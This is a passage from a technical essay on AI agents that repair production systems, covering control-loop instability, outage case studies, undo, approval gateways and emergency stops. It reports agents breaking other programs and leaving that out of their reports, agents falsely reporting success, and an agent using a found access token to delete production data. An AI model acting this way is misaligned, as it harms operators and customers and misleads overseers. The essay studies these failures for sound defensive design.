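Researchers outside operations have planted errors in memory to isolate their effect. In *MemDoctor* (2026), distorting a stored fact raised the rate of wrong answers by 43 percentage points in conversations about images, and 97% of the wrong answers cited the distorted record. When asked to find the error without being told that the answer was wrong, the model reported no problem in two thirds of cases. When given feedback about the wrong answer, it mostly attributed the error to its reasoning, because the record seemed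 to support the answer. An operations agent reviewing a failed repair could make the same mistake and leave the faulty record in place.

Deleting a bad record helps only partly. *StateWise* (2026) compared correct, corrupted and missing records and found that removing a corrupted one reduced harm but left the agent without information it needed. The error may also survive in later records after the first is deleted. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes how a wrong record can influence a new task, whose result then enters memory too.

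In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe a related process they call error reproduction, in which an agent follows a faulty rule, stores a record of what it did, and later derives the same rule from that record. They tested a design that keeps records of actions and outcomes, writes advice for each new task, and then discards the advice. It had the highest success rate in seven of nine combinations of model and task. The tasks covered simulated household jobs, online shopping and science experiments. Their evidence for error reproduction itself is weaker because it consists of associations between earlier and later rules. Such a cycle can go badly wrong without an attacker. In the experiment behind *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), a store to which an agent added records in good faith became 99% false.

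*Diviner* (2026), which describes a diagnosis agent for large-scale infrastructure, recommends using past incidents as a source of hypotheses and tests, then verifying each hypothesis with current evidence. However, a playbook based on a wrong diagnosis may contain a test that can't confirm the cause. If an agent once blamed a low memory limit for a crash caused by a wrong password, its playbook might tell the next agent to look for a low memory limit. Many healthy services have one, so the test would pass and the agent would repeat the mistake.

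## Several automatic loops acting on one system

An agent that repairs a production system works alongside automatic loops that already change the system. An autoscaler adds copies of a service when load rises and removes them when load falls. A health check takes failing copies out of use, retry logic resends requests that got no answer, and a deployment controller replaces copies that have disappeared. Each loop compares a measurement with a target and acts on the difference. Agents do the same, which is why *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) treats an agent on call as a form of control-system automation. When several loops run together, they can keep the system from settling, even if each works well alone.

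### Why corrections overshoot

Suppose *x* is the number of copies a service is short of, and a controller corrects a fraction *k* of the shortage at each step. The next shortage is

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - k\,x_t = (1-k)\,x_t$$

The shortage shrinks to zero whenever *k* is between 0 and 2. If *k* is 1, the first correction removes all of it. Between 1 and 2, the controller overshoots by less each time, and above 2, each overshoot is larger than the last.

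Measurements are rarely this fresh. If the controller's reading is one step old, the rule becomes

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - k\,x_{t-1}$$

Solutions of the form λᵗ must satisfy λ² − λ + *k* = 0. The two roots multiply to *k*, and both are smaller than 1 in size only when *k* is between 0 and 1. A full correction, which was ideal with fresh data, now cycles for ever. A service that starts six copies short goes through shortages of

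$$6,\ 6,\ 0,\ -6,\ -6,\ 0,\ 6,\ \ldots$$

where a negative number means too many copies. The controller adds six copies, then adds six more because its next reading predates the first addition. It later removes twelve for the same reason.

When two controllers act on the same system, their corrections add together. If two agents both read that a service is currently six copies short and each adds six, the service has six too many. Each then removes six, and the service is six short again. Their total *k* is 2, so the number of copies never settles, although either agent alone would have fixed the shortage in one step. If their readings were one step old, the swings would grow by about 41% a step on average.

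The total correction must be smaller when the readings are older. If they are *d* steps old, it must stay below 2cos(*d*π/(2*d* + 1)).

| Age of the reading, in steps | Limit on the total correction | Limit for each of two equal loops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.14 |

Real autoscalers have a minimum and a maximum number of copies, which limits the size of their swings. But an agent that investigates for several minutes acts on older data than an autoscaler, so it should make smaller changes or check the system's state again before acting. Running two copies of the same agent is especially risky, because they are likely to read the same telemetry and choose the same correction at the same time.

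### Controllers and agents that conflict

The model gives every controller the same target, but different teams often configure controllers with different goals. *Kivi* (Liu, Lim and colleagues, 2023) collects 16 failures in Kubernetes clusters that arose from interactions among controllers, their settings and outside events. In one, the scheduler, which assigns copies to machines, had to spread ten copies evenly over five machines while favouring one class of machine. It treated both goals as preferences and compromised between them. Another controller, the descheduler, enforced the even spread as a strict rule and evicted copies that broke it. The deployment controller replaced the evicted copies, the scheduler placed the new ones, and the descheduler evicted copies again, in an endless cycle. An agent that responded to the missing copies by restarting them would have become part of the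 same cycle.

In another case, an autoscaler's corrections distorted the measurement it relied on. New copies of a program used a lot of processor time while starting. The autoscaler treated this as heavy load and added more copies. Starting those kept the reading high, so it continued until it reached the maximum number of copies.

Such conflicts can occur in small systems. Liu and colleagues' tool, Kivi, searches every possible order of events in a simplified model of a cluster. It needed at most three machines and six copies to produce each failure in their test set. The method depends on knowing each controller's rules, so it can't cover a language model, but operators could run an agent against real controllers on a similarly small cluster.

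Two agents can conflict even if they never change the same object. In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran two agents on a live Kubernetes cluster where a faulty release had left three services running a bad image (the packaged program that each copy of a service runs). The first agent had to find and repair every affected service. The second had to prepare a canary (a trial deployment that later receives a small share of live traffic) with the same image as one of those services.

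The first agent listed the services before the canary existed. The second agent read the bad image before the first had replaced it, and built the canary from that image. The first agent's final check listed the canary, but the agent judged it outside the incident. Both agents reported success, and the bad image stayed in the canary, which was ready to receive customer traffic at the next release. If either agent had finished before the other began, the canary would have had the good image. On ten workloads in which agents competed over shared state, uncoordinated agents passed only 13% of trials.

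Agents also knowingly take resources that other programs are using. In *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026), each of 268 cases contains a program that is already using a resource the agent needs, such as disk space, a network port or graphics memory. Across 17 models, agents completed their own task and broke the existing one in 44.5% of runs. In 31.9% of those runs, the final report mentioned neither the conflict nor what the agent had done about it. Telling agents to leave existing tasks alone reduced the damage but did not prevent it.

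Every case contains a conflict, so these rates are weak evidence of how often agents would cause such damage in ordinary work. On a cluster, the damage may continue after the first action. If an agent stops a program to free memory, the deployment controller may restart it, and the agent and controller could keep undoing each other's actions.

### Overload that outlasts its trigger

Interacting loops can turn a brief disturbance into a long outage. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) described a pattern in which a temporary trigger overloads a system, and the system's own reactions keep it overloaded after the trigger has gone. Brooker (2021), an engineer at AWS, recommended the paper but thought it overstated its novelty, since control engineers and operations researchers already knew such problems well.

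*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) explains why operators accept the risk of an overload that sustains itself. For example, a system whose database can handle 300 requests a second can serve 3,000 a second if a cache answers 90% of them. The cache makes the system much cheaper to run, but an empty cache would send all 3,000 requests to the database. If the database then answers too late for callers to store the results, the cache stays empty and the overload continues. An agent could start this failure by restarting the cache to clear a memory alert.

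Huang and colleagues studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, most of them from public incident reports. These included at least four of AWS's 15 major outages over a decade. Retries sustained more than half of the failures. The sample shows that metastable failures can be very damaging, but it can't show how common they are because public reports favour severe incidents.

A simulation by Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, shows how retries keep an overload going. A server can handle 35 requests per step and receives 30 new ones, and clients resend any request that goes unanswered for four steps. If *P* requests are overdue, they add about *P*/4 retries per step. The server is then overloaded when

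$$30 + \frac{P}{4} > 35, \quad \text{or} \quad P > 20$$

The backlog from a short surge in traffic cleared by itself. After a longer surge, the backlog kept growing even though traffic had returned to normal, because the server spent much of its time handling retries of requests it had already answered.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues trace metastable failures to a cycle of components, each of which can disturb the next while trying to stabilise itself. They prove that, in their model, a metastable failure can't happen without such a cycle. The order of events also matters, so a cycle doesn't always lead to failure. In the simulation, a server that handled original requests before retries would recover.

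The self-sustaining overloads in SREGym are failures of this kind. In one, Clark and colleagues set up a hotel booking application in which calls between services time out after 50 milliseconds and allow 30 retries. They send it 3,000 requests a second, then briefly overload its processors. If every attempt timed out and was retried immediately, one call could produce 31 attempts in about a second and a half. Agents reliably found the bad retry settings but never connected them with the other cause, a tight resource limit. In one run, Codex found the limit but then dismissed the retry settings as a side effect.

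These agents often restart services, which can make an overload worse. Suppose ten copies of a service are each 90% busy. Restarting one leaves nine to do the same work, so each is 100% busy and has no spare capacity for the backlog. A restart can also help by clearing a queue of useless retries, and several operators in the survey by Huang and colleagues recovered this way. More than half of the recoveries in the survey involved reducing the load directly, by rejecting or slowing requests.

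GitHub's outage of 17 August 2026 combined a failed autoscaler with two kinds of retry. Hochstein's *Tough days at GitHub, a continuing series* (2026) quotes the company's account. As traffic reached a new peak, a helper program that carries a service's network traffic, called a sidecar, hit its limit. The autoscaler didn't add capacity because its policy measured the service but not the sidecar. The overload spread to four load balancers, logins failed, and retries added more load. Slow replies also triggered a previously unknown bug in the code editor VS Code, which raised requests to one login service from 7,000–9,000 a second to 70,000–100,000.

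GitHub's engineers couldn't update every customer's editor during the outage, so they blocked the excess requests at the load balancers and then readmitted them gradually. The outage lasted almost eight hours. *GitHub, autoscaling, and the component substitution fallacy* (Hochstein, 2026) warns against correcting only the autoscaling policy. Large systems always contain defective components and mostly keep running, so engineers also need to study how the components interact. An agent that looks for a single root cause is poorly suited to studying these interactions.

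### The AWS outage of October 2025

On 19 and 20 October 2025, a chain of automatic reactions, none involving a language model, disrupted AWS's Northern Virginia region for more than 14 hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to the automation that maintained DNS records for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on.

A program called the Planner regularly produced plans listing which load balancers the records should point to. Three independent workers, called Enactors, applied the plans, so that updates could continue if one failed. Each worker checked once, before it started applying a plan, that the plan was newer than the one in force.

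Just before 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, one worker was running unusually slowly. While it retried its updates, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second worker applied one of them to every address. The second worker then began deleting plans much older than its own. At the same time, the slow worker applied its old plan to DynamoDB's main regional address, relying on a check that was now out of date. The second worker then deleted that plan while it was in use, which removed every network address from the main record. The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented any worker from applying another plan, so people had to repair it by hand.

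Engineers found the source by 12:38 a.m. and restored the records by 2:25, but restoring them set off a second failure. EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines, can start new ones only on physical servers with a current lease, an internal record that a management program renews every few minutes. That program depends on DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring for more than two and a half hours. When it tried to re-establish them, it had so many to process that the work timed out before it finished, and each timeout added more work to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. After several attempts to fix it, engineers limited incoming work at 4:14 a.m. and restarted selected hosts, which cleared the queues. All servers had leases by 5:28.

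New machines could now start, but a backlog in another program delayed their network settings. The health checker for AWS's network load balancers put some of these machines into service too early. Its checks then alternated between failing and passing, even on healthy equipment, so working capacity went in and out of use. The extra activity slowed the health checker, and the delays triggered an automatic failover that removed still more capacity. At 9:36 a.m., engineers switched off automatic failover, which brought the healthy capacity back.

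EC2 recovered fully at 1:50 p.m., about 11 hours after DynamoDB. An agent assigned only to the DynamoDB incident could have found a healthy database at 2:40 a.m. and declared the incident resolved.

An agent might have spotted the empty DNS record sooner than people did, but it would face the same problems. The race between workers happened only because one of them was unusually slow, and an agent routinely takes minutes between reading a system's state and changing it. False health readings could also lead an agent to replace working machines when new ones can't start. During the outage, conventional automation similarly tried to replace the machines behind some data warehouses whose credentials had expired, which left those warehouses unusable until new machines were available. An agent could also lose its tools, just as AWS's engineers had to repair some of theirs before they could continue.

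On 23 September 2026, planned maintenance on a main database at GitHub failed and automation started an emergency switch to another one, according to the company's account quoted in Hochstein's *Quick thoughts on GitHub’s Sept 23 incident* (2026). Several replicas (synchronised copies of the database) then couldn't resume copying, which left GitHub with too little database capacity. Errors lasted about three hours, and clearing the backlog took until the next day.

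### Coordinating the loops, and what it costs

Operators can require agents to change a system one at a time, which the design of Stratus relies on. This rule prevents the race defined in *S-Bus* (2026), in which two agents read the same version of something and one silently overwrites the other's change. If each agent also waits for the other to finish before reading the system, the canary failure can't happen either.

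Locking reduces speed because an agent may hold a lock for minutes while it reasons. In experiments by Lyu and colleagues, agents that locked what they read and wrote were only 1.04 times as fast as agents taking turns, and they often deadlocked, each waiting for something another had locked. Letting agents run freely and restarting any whose data had changed was 0.93 times as fast as taking turns and used 1.83 times as many tokens.

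Lyu and colleagues' system, CoAgent, notifies an agent when something the agent has read changes, and the agent redoes only the affected steps. This was 1.4 times as fast as having agents take turns, and the two methods' success rates were within 5% of each other. But CoAgent needs a way to undo each change, and it relies on agents to judge whether a change matters, which they got wrong in 5% of trials.

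A lock shared by agents doesn't stop an autoscaler from acting. If a repair needs a fixed number of copies, the agent can change the autoscaler's limits instead of adding copies itself, or it can pause the autoscaler during the repair. A paused autoscaler can't respond to a surge in traffic, so the pause should end automatically if the agent stops.

Waiting periods keep a controller from acting again before its last correction has taken effect. Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe an incident at a large gaming company in which a cluster manager put unresponsive servers to sleep and woke idle ones to replace them. After some servers crashed, the others became so busy that they missed their regular status messages, so the manager put them to sleep too. Servers went to sleep at once but took longer to wake, so the remaining ones became even more overloaded. The number of active servers kept rising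 and falling even after the crashed ones had recovered.

The redesigned manager's delay before sleep is longer than the wake-up time plus the time allowed for a missed status message. If waking takes three minutes and the manager allows one minute for a message, it must wait more than four minutes. Farahbakhsh and colleagues prove that this ends the cycle in their model. However, a server that is running but returning wrong answers also stays in service for those extra minutes.

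Damping means correcting only part of the error at each step. When readings are one step old, the largest correction that never overshoots is a quarter of the error, and reducing the error to about 1% takes ten steps. With current readings, a full correction removes the error in one step. Retry logic can use a form of damping called exponential backoff, in which a client waits longer after each failed attempt. This also makes customers wait longer when a request fails the first time. Handling original requests before retries can avoid that delay.

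A limit on how much capacity automation may remove protects against bad health data. Suppose a service has 20 copies and needs 14 to carry its load. If a faulty health check reports that ten have failed, removing all ten would overload the rest, while a limit of six would leave enough. The limit does little harm even if the ten copies really are broken. Ten working copies and four broken ones would remain in use, so about 71% of requests would succeed. Without the limit, the ten working copies could still serve at most 71% of requests. The limit is riskier if the broken copies return wrong data instead of errors, because customers may act on it.

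After the October outage, AWS said it would add such a limit to its load balancers. Google applies a similar rule to agents. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe a control system that checks for spare capacity before it takes a group of machines out of service, and applies a global rate limit to all callers, whether agents or people, so that several loops together can't exceed what one loop may do. The limit also slows an engineer who has correctly diagnosed the incident and needs to move traffic quickly.

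## Rollback, action limits and approval rules

An agent with write access will sometimes make a wrong repair without detecting the error. Designers try to limit the damage by making changes reversible, restricting how much an agent can change before someone notices, and requiring a person to approve the riskiest changes.

### Undoing a repair that makes things worse

Undo is central to Stratus, the research system that Clark and colleagues tested on SREGym. Stratus divides the work among four agents. The detection and diagnosis agents can only read the system under repair. A mitigation agent plans and makes repairs, and an undo agent reverses them if the system under repair gets worse. An ordinary program, not a language model, decides which agent runs next.

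The mitigation agent works in transactions, a term from databases for a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. Chen and colleagues calculate the severity of the system's problems before and after each transaction:

$$\text{severity} = w_1 \times \text{alerts} + w_2 \times \text{broken service targets} + w_3 \times \text{unhealthy machines}$$

The weights are positive numbers, and a total outage counts as infinite severity. If severity is the same or lower after the transaction, the changes stay. If it is higher, the undo agent works backwards through a record of the changes and restores each object to its earlier state.

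In one example, severity is 15 when the agent begins. The agent stops a service, installs a bad image and starts three copies of it, and severity rises to 24 and then 30. Because severity is now higher than when the agent began, the undo agent reverses these actions, and severity returns to 15.

Chen and colleagues call the resulting guarantee transactional non-regression, which means that severity, measured between transactions, never exceeds its level when the agent started. They prove it by showing that no step leaves severity higher than it was before. Reading the system doesn't change it, a transaction is kept only if it didn't raise severity, and undoing a transaction restores the system's earlier state.

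The guarantee depends on three assumptions. Only one agent at a time can change the system (exclusive writing), undoing a transaction restores the earlier state exactly (faithful undo), and each transaction has a maximum length (bounded risk). Chen and colleagues set this maximum at 20 commands after finding that success rates levelled off at about 15 steps.

The Stratus paper tests the full system on the repair problems in two live benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench. It also tests versions that could retry but not undo their changes, and versions that had only one attempt. All the results below use GPT-4o.

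| System | AIOpsLab (13 problems) | ITBench (18 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Best other agent | 46.2% | 9.2% |
| Stratus | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| Stratus, retry without undo | 23.1% | 50.0% |
| Stratus, one attempt | 15.4% | 11.1% |

Of 13 AIOpsLab problems, a single attempt solved two, retrying without undo solved three, and retrying from the restored state solved nine. Failed repairs apparently left the system harder to fix, though 13 problems are too few to measure the benefit of undo precisely. The full agent system took an average of 812 seconds per problem, compared with 73 seconds for a single attempt.

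Undo made no difference on ITBench, where most of Stratus's successes came from restarting failing copies. Many of its other changes were mistakes it could easily correct on the next attempt, such as asking for an image that doesn't exist.

With Claude Sonnet 4.6, a newer model than GPT-4o, Stratus repaired 78.5% of failures on SREGym without background noise, the highest rate of any combination of agent and model. Clark and colleagues, several of whom also built Stratus, credit undo and retry. But they did not test Stratus without undo, and Claude Code repaired about 76% with the same model. With noise, Stratus fell to 61.1% while Claude Code stayed at about 76%. One possible reason is that Stratus's severity score can't distinguish a passing disturbance from damage done by a repair, so an unrelated alert could make Stratus undo a good repair.

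### Where the guarantee stops

Stratus's exclusive write lock applies only to its own agents. Engineers, customers and autoscalers can still change the system during a transaction. Suppose the agent records that the payment service has five copies, and the autoscaler then adds seven because traffic is rising. If the repair fails and the undo agent restores the recorded state, the service could drop back to five copies at its busiest time.

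Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, used small synthetic files to test undoing an agent's edit after someone else had edited the same file. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit erased the other person's work in all eight trials. In a test with Git, a tool that records the history of a project's files, a standard undo command removed a colleague's newer change from the history and left the agent's change in place.

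More selective methods did better. A merge removed only the agent's edit to a file when the other edit was in a separate paragraph. When both edits were on the same line, the software changed nothing and left the decision to a person. Waghmare and Sufi reversed a database change only if the record still held the value the agent had written. This preserved later work but sometimes left the agent's mistake uncorrected.

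An agent can't restore deleted data unless a copy exists. Stratus moves files to a backup volume instead of deleting them, and it blocks some destructive commands. Data inside applications is harder to protect. If an agent empties a queue of orders, restoring the queue's Kubernetes settings won't bring the orders back. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult when applications keep their own state or interact with the outside world.

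Messages already sent are harder to roll back. According to Waghmare and Sufi, exact restoration requires a full record of the earlier state and the authority to write it back. It also requires that no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state. A customer who receives a mistaken "payment failed" message may buy from another shop before the agent can undo anything.

*Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) describes software that deals with this problem in an e-mail system. The software rewinds the whole system to an earlier time, lets an operator repair it, and then replays what users did in the meantime. If a message that someone has already read changes or disappears, the software sends that person an explanation. It also waits, typically four hours, before telling a sender that delivery has failed, so that the operator has time to correct a wrong setting and deliver the message.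 An operations agent could likewise hold back customer notices until its repair passes verification, although a payment confirmation can't wait for hours.

If nothing can restore the earlier state, an agent may be able to compensate for the harm, for example by refunding a double payment. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends explicit authorisation for any action without such a remedy. It also warns that compensation becomes harder when several agents' actions interleave. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, reports that rollback was the rarest capability it found and that reversing outside effects, such as payments, was even rarer.

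The 20-command limit caps the length of a transaction but not the harm it can do, since a single command can delete a database and 20 label changes may do nothing. Problems in the middle of a transaction also affect customers. In the bad-image example, the severity of 30 is hidden from other agents but not from customers, and the later return to 15 doesn't help a customer whose payment failed at that point.

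Even if all three assumptions hold, a repair can do harm that the severity score doesn't measure. Suppose the payment incident begins with six alerts, three broken service targets and two unhealthy machines. With every weight set to one, severity is 11. If the agent then empties the order queue, the system speeds up and severity falls to zero. Stratus would accept this repair even though it destroyed customers' orders. It could also accept a repair that deleted a backup, exposed private data or removed a security patch, since none of these necessarily raises an alert.

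The proof also assumes that the system doesn't change while agents read it. But the payment service's memory keeps filling during the diagnosis, so severity can rise above its starting level before the agent changes anything. The guarantee therefore helps protect against repairs that visibly make an outage worse, but it can't ensure that the service stays as healthy as the agent found it.

### Matching approval to reversibility

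If some changes can't be undone, an agent needs to know which ones before it acts. Waghmare and Sufi propose five classes, each with a default rule. The table's examples apply these classes to operations.

| Class | Example | Default rule |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Read a log | Act alone |
| Restorable | Change a private setting after saving the old value | Act, then notify |
| Compensable | Rent extra machines that the agent can return at a known cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
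| Hard to recover | Withdraw an engineer's access | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | Destroy the only copy of some data | Never act alone |

Approval is worthwhile only if it prevents enough harm to justify the delay. Suppose it takes 15 minutes, during which the outage continues, and that the reviewer stops every harmful action and no good ones. If an action has probability *p* of causing *H* extra minutes of outage, approval shortens outages on average when

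$$p \times H > 15$$

For an action that could cause a ten-hour outage, approval is worthwhile if the chance of harm is above 2.5%. For a restart that would waste 20 minutes at worst, the chance of harm would have to exceed 75%. Real reviewers make mistakes, which raises both thresholds.

Rules based on reversibility could interrupt agents often. Waghmare and Sufi applied a set of these rules to 1,209 recorded runs of ordinary tasks from two general agent benchmarks. The rules would have produced 1,904 approval requests, and only 119 of the 770 successful runs (15%) would have finished without one. Requiring approval only for high-severity actions would have cut the requests to 1,087. But in a separate set of runs with successful attacks, that narrower rule covered only 9 of the 29 harmful actions the researchers could identify, while the broader rules covered all 29. Coverage of 11 of those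 29 depended on treating web visits as a way for data to leak.

People may also disagree about what is reversible. When Sufi used AI assistance to review 148 tools, his ratings matched the project's draft classification for only 75. He rated 67 of the others as harder to reverse than the draft did. The ratings depend heavily on what counts as an effect, such as whether an automatic notification makes an otherwise reversible change irreversible.

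### Google's safety gateway

Google separates the agent that chooses a repair from the software that carries it out. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe how AI Operator, the agent that investigates alerts, sends repairs through a gateway called Actus. For example, AI Operator might identify one group of machines as faulty and send Actus a request to stop routing traffic to it.

AI Operator can't run a command to do this itself. It chooses from the tools that the gateway offers for the situation and submits a request. The gateway then fills in the details to produce a specific plan that software can check.

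The gateway then confirms that the request concerns an open incident and that no other action conflicts with it. It applies the capacity check and global rate limit, then does a dry run, which predicts the result without changing production. A dry run can catch an invalid command or an unexpectedly large target, but it may miss problems that appear only under real traffic. For example, a rollback's dry run could succeed even if the old release can't read today's payment records.

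The decision also depends on circumstances, since moving traffic away from a group of machines may be safe at night but dangerous when regional traffic peaks. The gateway therefore checks the time of day, other incidents, deployments in progress and the remaining error budget. If the risk is too high, it sends the request to an engineer for approval instead of letting the agent act alone.

After the change, the gateway keeps checking whether it succeeded. Engineers can also use an emergency stop, called the Red Button, to pause every agent's actions, block new ones, or withdraw permission to act alone across all of Google's systems. The Red Button can interrupt a plan partway through, which is another reason to give agents only plans that are safe to stop between steps.

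A gateway protects production only if agents can't bypass it. Google therefore doesn't give agents the standing access their developers have, and wants the underlying tools to block dangerous changes from any caller. At PocketOS, by contrast, a coding agent found a powerful access token and used it to delete production data. Papapanagiotou and colleagues give no figures for how often their gateway stops harmful repairs or delays good ones, so the size of its benefit is unknown.

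Azure's network agents work under similar limits on how often they act and how many devices they affect at once. Malik reports that the system also estimates which customers an action could harm, blocks actions above a threshold, and saves each device's configuration before changing it.

### A bound on the damage

Engineers use the term blast radius for how much of a system one action can harm if it goes wrong. For an agent that keeps repeating a bad action, the total damage also depends on how fast it acts and how long it continues:

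$$\text{servers affected} \le \text{actions per minute} \times \text{servers per action} \times \text{minutes until stopped}$$

An agent that takes two actions a minute, each on five servers, can affect up to 100 servers if nobody notices a problem for ten minutes and the agent then stops immediately. If stopping it takes another five minutes, it can affect up to 150. A single emergency stop is useful because it can shorten that delay.

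Halving any term halves the damage, but some of these changes slow correct repairs more than others. The last column shows how long the same agent would take to repair 40 servers correctly.

| Limit | Most servers harmed | Time for a correct repair |
|---|---|---|
| Original limits | 100 | 4 minutes |
| Half as many actions per minute | 50 | 8 minutes |
| Half as many servers per action, on average | 50 | 8 minutes |
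| Someone notices in half the time | 50 | 4 minutes |
| All of these | 12 | 16 minutes |

Earlier detection is the only one of these changes that doesn't slow good repairs, but some faults take a long time to appear. If the release with the unlimited cache took six hours to show a problem, the original limits would let an agent install it on 3,600 servers in that time. A cap on the total number of servers changed works better for such faults. The agent might change 20 servers and then have to wait until they had run normally for more than six hours.

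With three such agents, separate allowances would raise the ten-minute bound from 100 servers to 300, a problem that Google's global rate limit avoids.

After the October 2025 outage, AWS promised to limit capacity removal for its load balancers, as it had done for a maintenance tool after a 2017 outage. An engineer's incorrect input to that tool had caused a major outage of S3, Amazon's storage service. AWS concluded that the tool had removed too much capacity too quickly, so it slowed the tool down and stopped it from taking any subsystem below its minimum capacity.

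All these limits are based on the number of servers, which is only a rough measure of harm. A single wrong change to a shared load balancer can affect every customer, so shared components need stricter limits than ordinary servers.

### When rollback is unsafe

Rolling back to an earlier release removes the faulty change but also every other change made since that release. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call this the Intervening Pull Request Problem (a pull request is a proposed code change). They expect it to get worse as AI speeds up programming, because more fixes will arrive between a fault's introduction and its discovery.

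Suppose a team makes 20 changes a day and discovers a fault after two days, so a rollback would remove 40 changes. If one change in 50 fixes a security hole, the chance of removing at least one such fix is

$$1 - 0.98^{40} \approx 55\%$$

At four times the pace, the rollback would remove 160 changes, and the chance would be 96%. An attacker who can mislead an agent through its telemetry might trigger a rollback to reopen a known vulnerability.

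Rollbacks need to remain possible because security fixes can be faulty. *Design for Recovery*, a chapter by Joyner, McCune and colleagues in a Google book, describes ways to block only dangerous versions. For ordinary applications, the deployment system can keep a list of versions it won't install. Software that updates itself, such as the firmware built into a machine, can store a minimum security version and reject anything below it.

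Raising that minimum too early can block a needed rollback. Suppose release 2 fixes a security hole in release 1. At first the minimum stays the same, so operators can return to release 1 if the fix causes trouble. Once release 2 has proved stable, release 3 raises the minimum, and machines that install it no longer accept release 1.

An agent's rollback tool should apply similar checks to every attempt. Joyner and colleagues warn that an attacker may move a system back one version at a time until it reaches a vulnerable one. An agent that responds to each failed repair by trying a slightly older release could do the same by accident.

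A restored version may also fail because time has passed. For example, a recovery process that replays signed transactions can reject them if the signing certificates have expired.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues recommend switching off the faulty feature instead of rolling back the whole release. For the payment service, disabling the new cache would stop memory from filling and keep any of the release's security fixes. This works only if the developers built a switch for the cache. Otherwise, the team can write a patch, perhaps with AI assistance, but it would then be installing new code during an incident.

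### Fixed rules and unusual repairs

Google's gateway and Stratus's command filter both run outside the language model and enforce fixed rules. A fixed rule produces the same result for the same input every time, and text that an attacker plants in a log has no effect on it. The rule also continues to apply when a company replaces the model.

Simple actions are easier to check with such rules. Stratus allows only one plain command at a time because Chen and colleagues could not verify every possible combination of commands. It also blocks commands that wait for someone to type a reply. Without this filter, about 10% of the commands it issued with GPT-4o would have made it hang.

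Fixed rules can still miss dangerous actions. For example, a database query that begins with SELECT normally only reads data, but it can call a function that changes it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their filter may not catch every destructive command.

The main argument against restricting repairs to a fixed list, made by Brown and Patterson, is that the most confusing failures are often new, so a list of familiar actions is least useful when operators most need help. The AWS outage of October 2025 supports this, because engineers ended part of it by switching off automatic failover. A rule against an agent disabling safety mechanisms would usually be sensible, but it would have blocked that repair.

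However, Brown and Patterson designed for human operators and could allow them almost any repair because the software could rewind the whole system. Agents in production rarely have that protection. They are also less reliable on unfamiliar failures, as the SREGym results showed. An agent's unusual repair is therefore most likely to be wrong in the same incidents where fixed rules are most restrictive. This favours sending the repair to a person over letting the agent make an exception to the rules.

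Joyner and colleagues recommend building tools that can make changes as fast as anyone might ever need, even in an emergency, then adding separate limits that people can adjust. An engineer who decides that a repair must reach 500 servers at once can raise the limit and still use the well-tested everyday tool. The agent should be able to request a higher limit but not set one, because its reasons may rest on the same wrong diagnosis as the repair.

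## Handing a failed repair over to people

Sending an unusual repair to an engineer helps only if the engineer can take over. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives reasons to doubt that they can, drawn from industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the rest to operators, so operators get the hardest cases. Operators also lose the routine work that used to prepare them for those cases.

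In studies Bainbridge cites, experienced operators moved a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced ones made it swing around the target. An experienced operator who has only been watching an automatic plant may become inexperienced again. Knowledge also fades, because people most easily recall what they use often. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Those who ran plants by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to find out, but an operator who answers a sudden alarm has to act without that knowledge.

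### The argument over who responds first

In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, Tane (2026) argues that companies keep alarms few and share out on-call duty because alarms wake engineers and take up their attention. An agent can investigate at almost no cost, so Tane would run thousands of checks where a team now runs fifty, and let agents close the false alarms and fix what they can. They would page a person only for something new, with the evidence already assembled. Tane, who is building a company on this idea, wants investigations to end in a proposed code change, so engineers would still judge many of the fixes. The extra checks would also produce more false alarms, which would do little harm only as long as the agent can't act on them without approval.

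Hochstein, replying to Tane, expects agents to resolve many incidents, but he worries about the complex one that an agent tries to repair and makes worse, perhaps several times, before anyone else gets involved. The engineer then has to understand both a problem that was too hard for the agent and everything the agent has done to the system since. Hochstein can imagine engineers fighting agents that keep trying to help. He doesn't expect better models to remove the danger, because their behaviour may become more complex without becoming more like a colleague's.

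Both want people to handle what is new. They disagree about whether an agent will recognise it in time.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues at Google call it "counterproductive" to preserve manual intervention skills artificially when manual work can't keep up with the number of changes. They want engineers to design the limits on agents, prepare the verified examples used to test them, and govern what the agents do. However, Google still needs people who can make repairs, because its AI Operator hands an incident to a person when it can't find the cause or when the incident falls outside its limits.

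A study of conventional automation gives some idea of how often people end up in that position. The VOID, a research group, collects public incident reports. In *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software*, Nash (2024) searched more than 10,000 of these reports for terms such as "automated", "load balancer" and "retry storm". The search found 459 reports, which a first round of reading and labelling cut to 189. The labels recorded whether automation had detected the problem, contributed to it, hindered the repair or helped to solve it, whether people had to step in, and whether automation appeared in the follow-up work.

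Nash found that people had to intervene in 75% of the incidents that involved automation, and that automation played several roles in incidents and could unexpectedly make them worse. The 75% figure suggests that when a failure is serious enough to write up, people usually have to finish the repair. It doesn't measure how often automation fails, because companies seldom publish a report about a fault that software repaired before anyone noticed.

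### When to page

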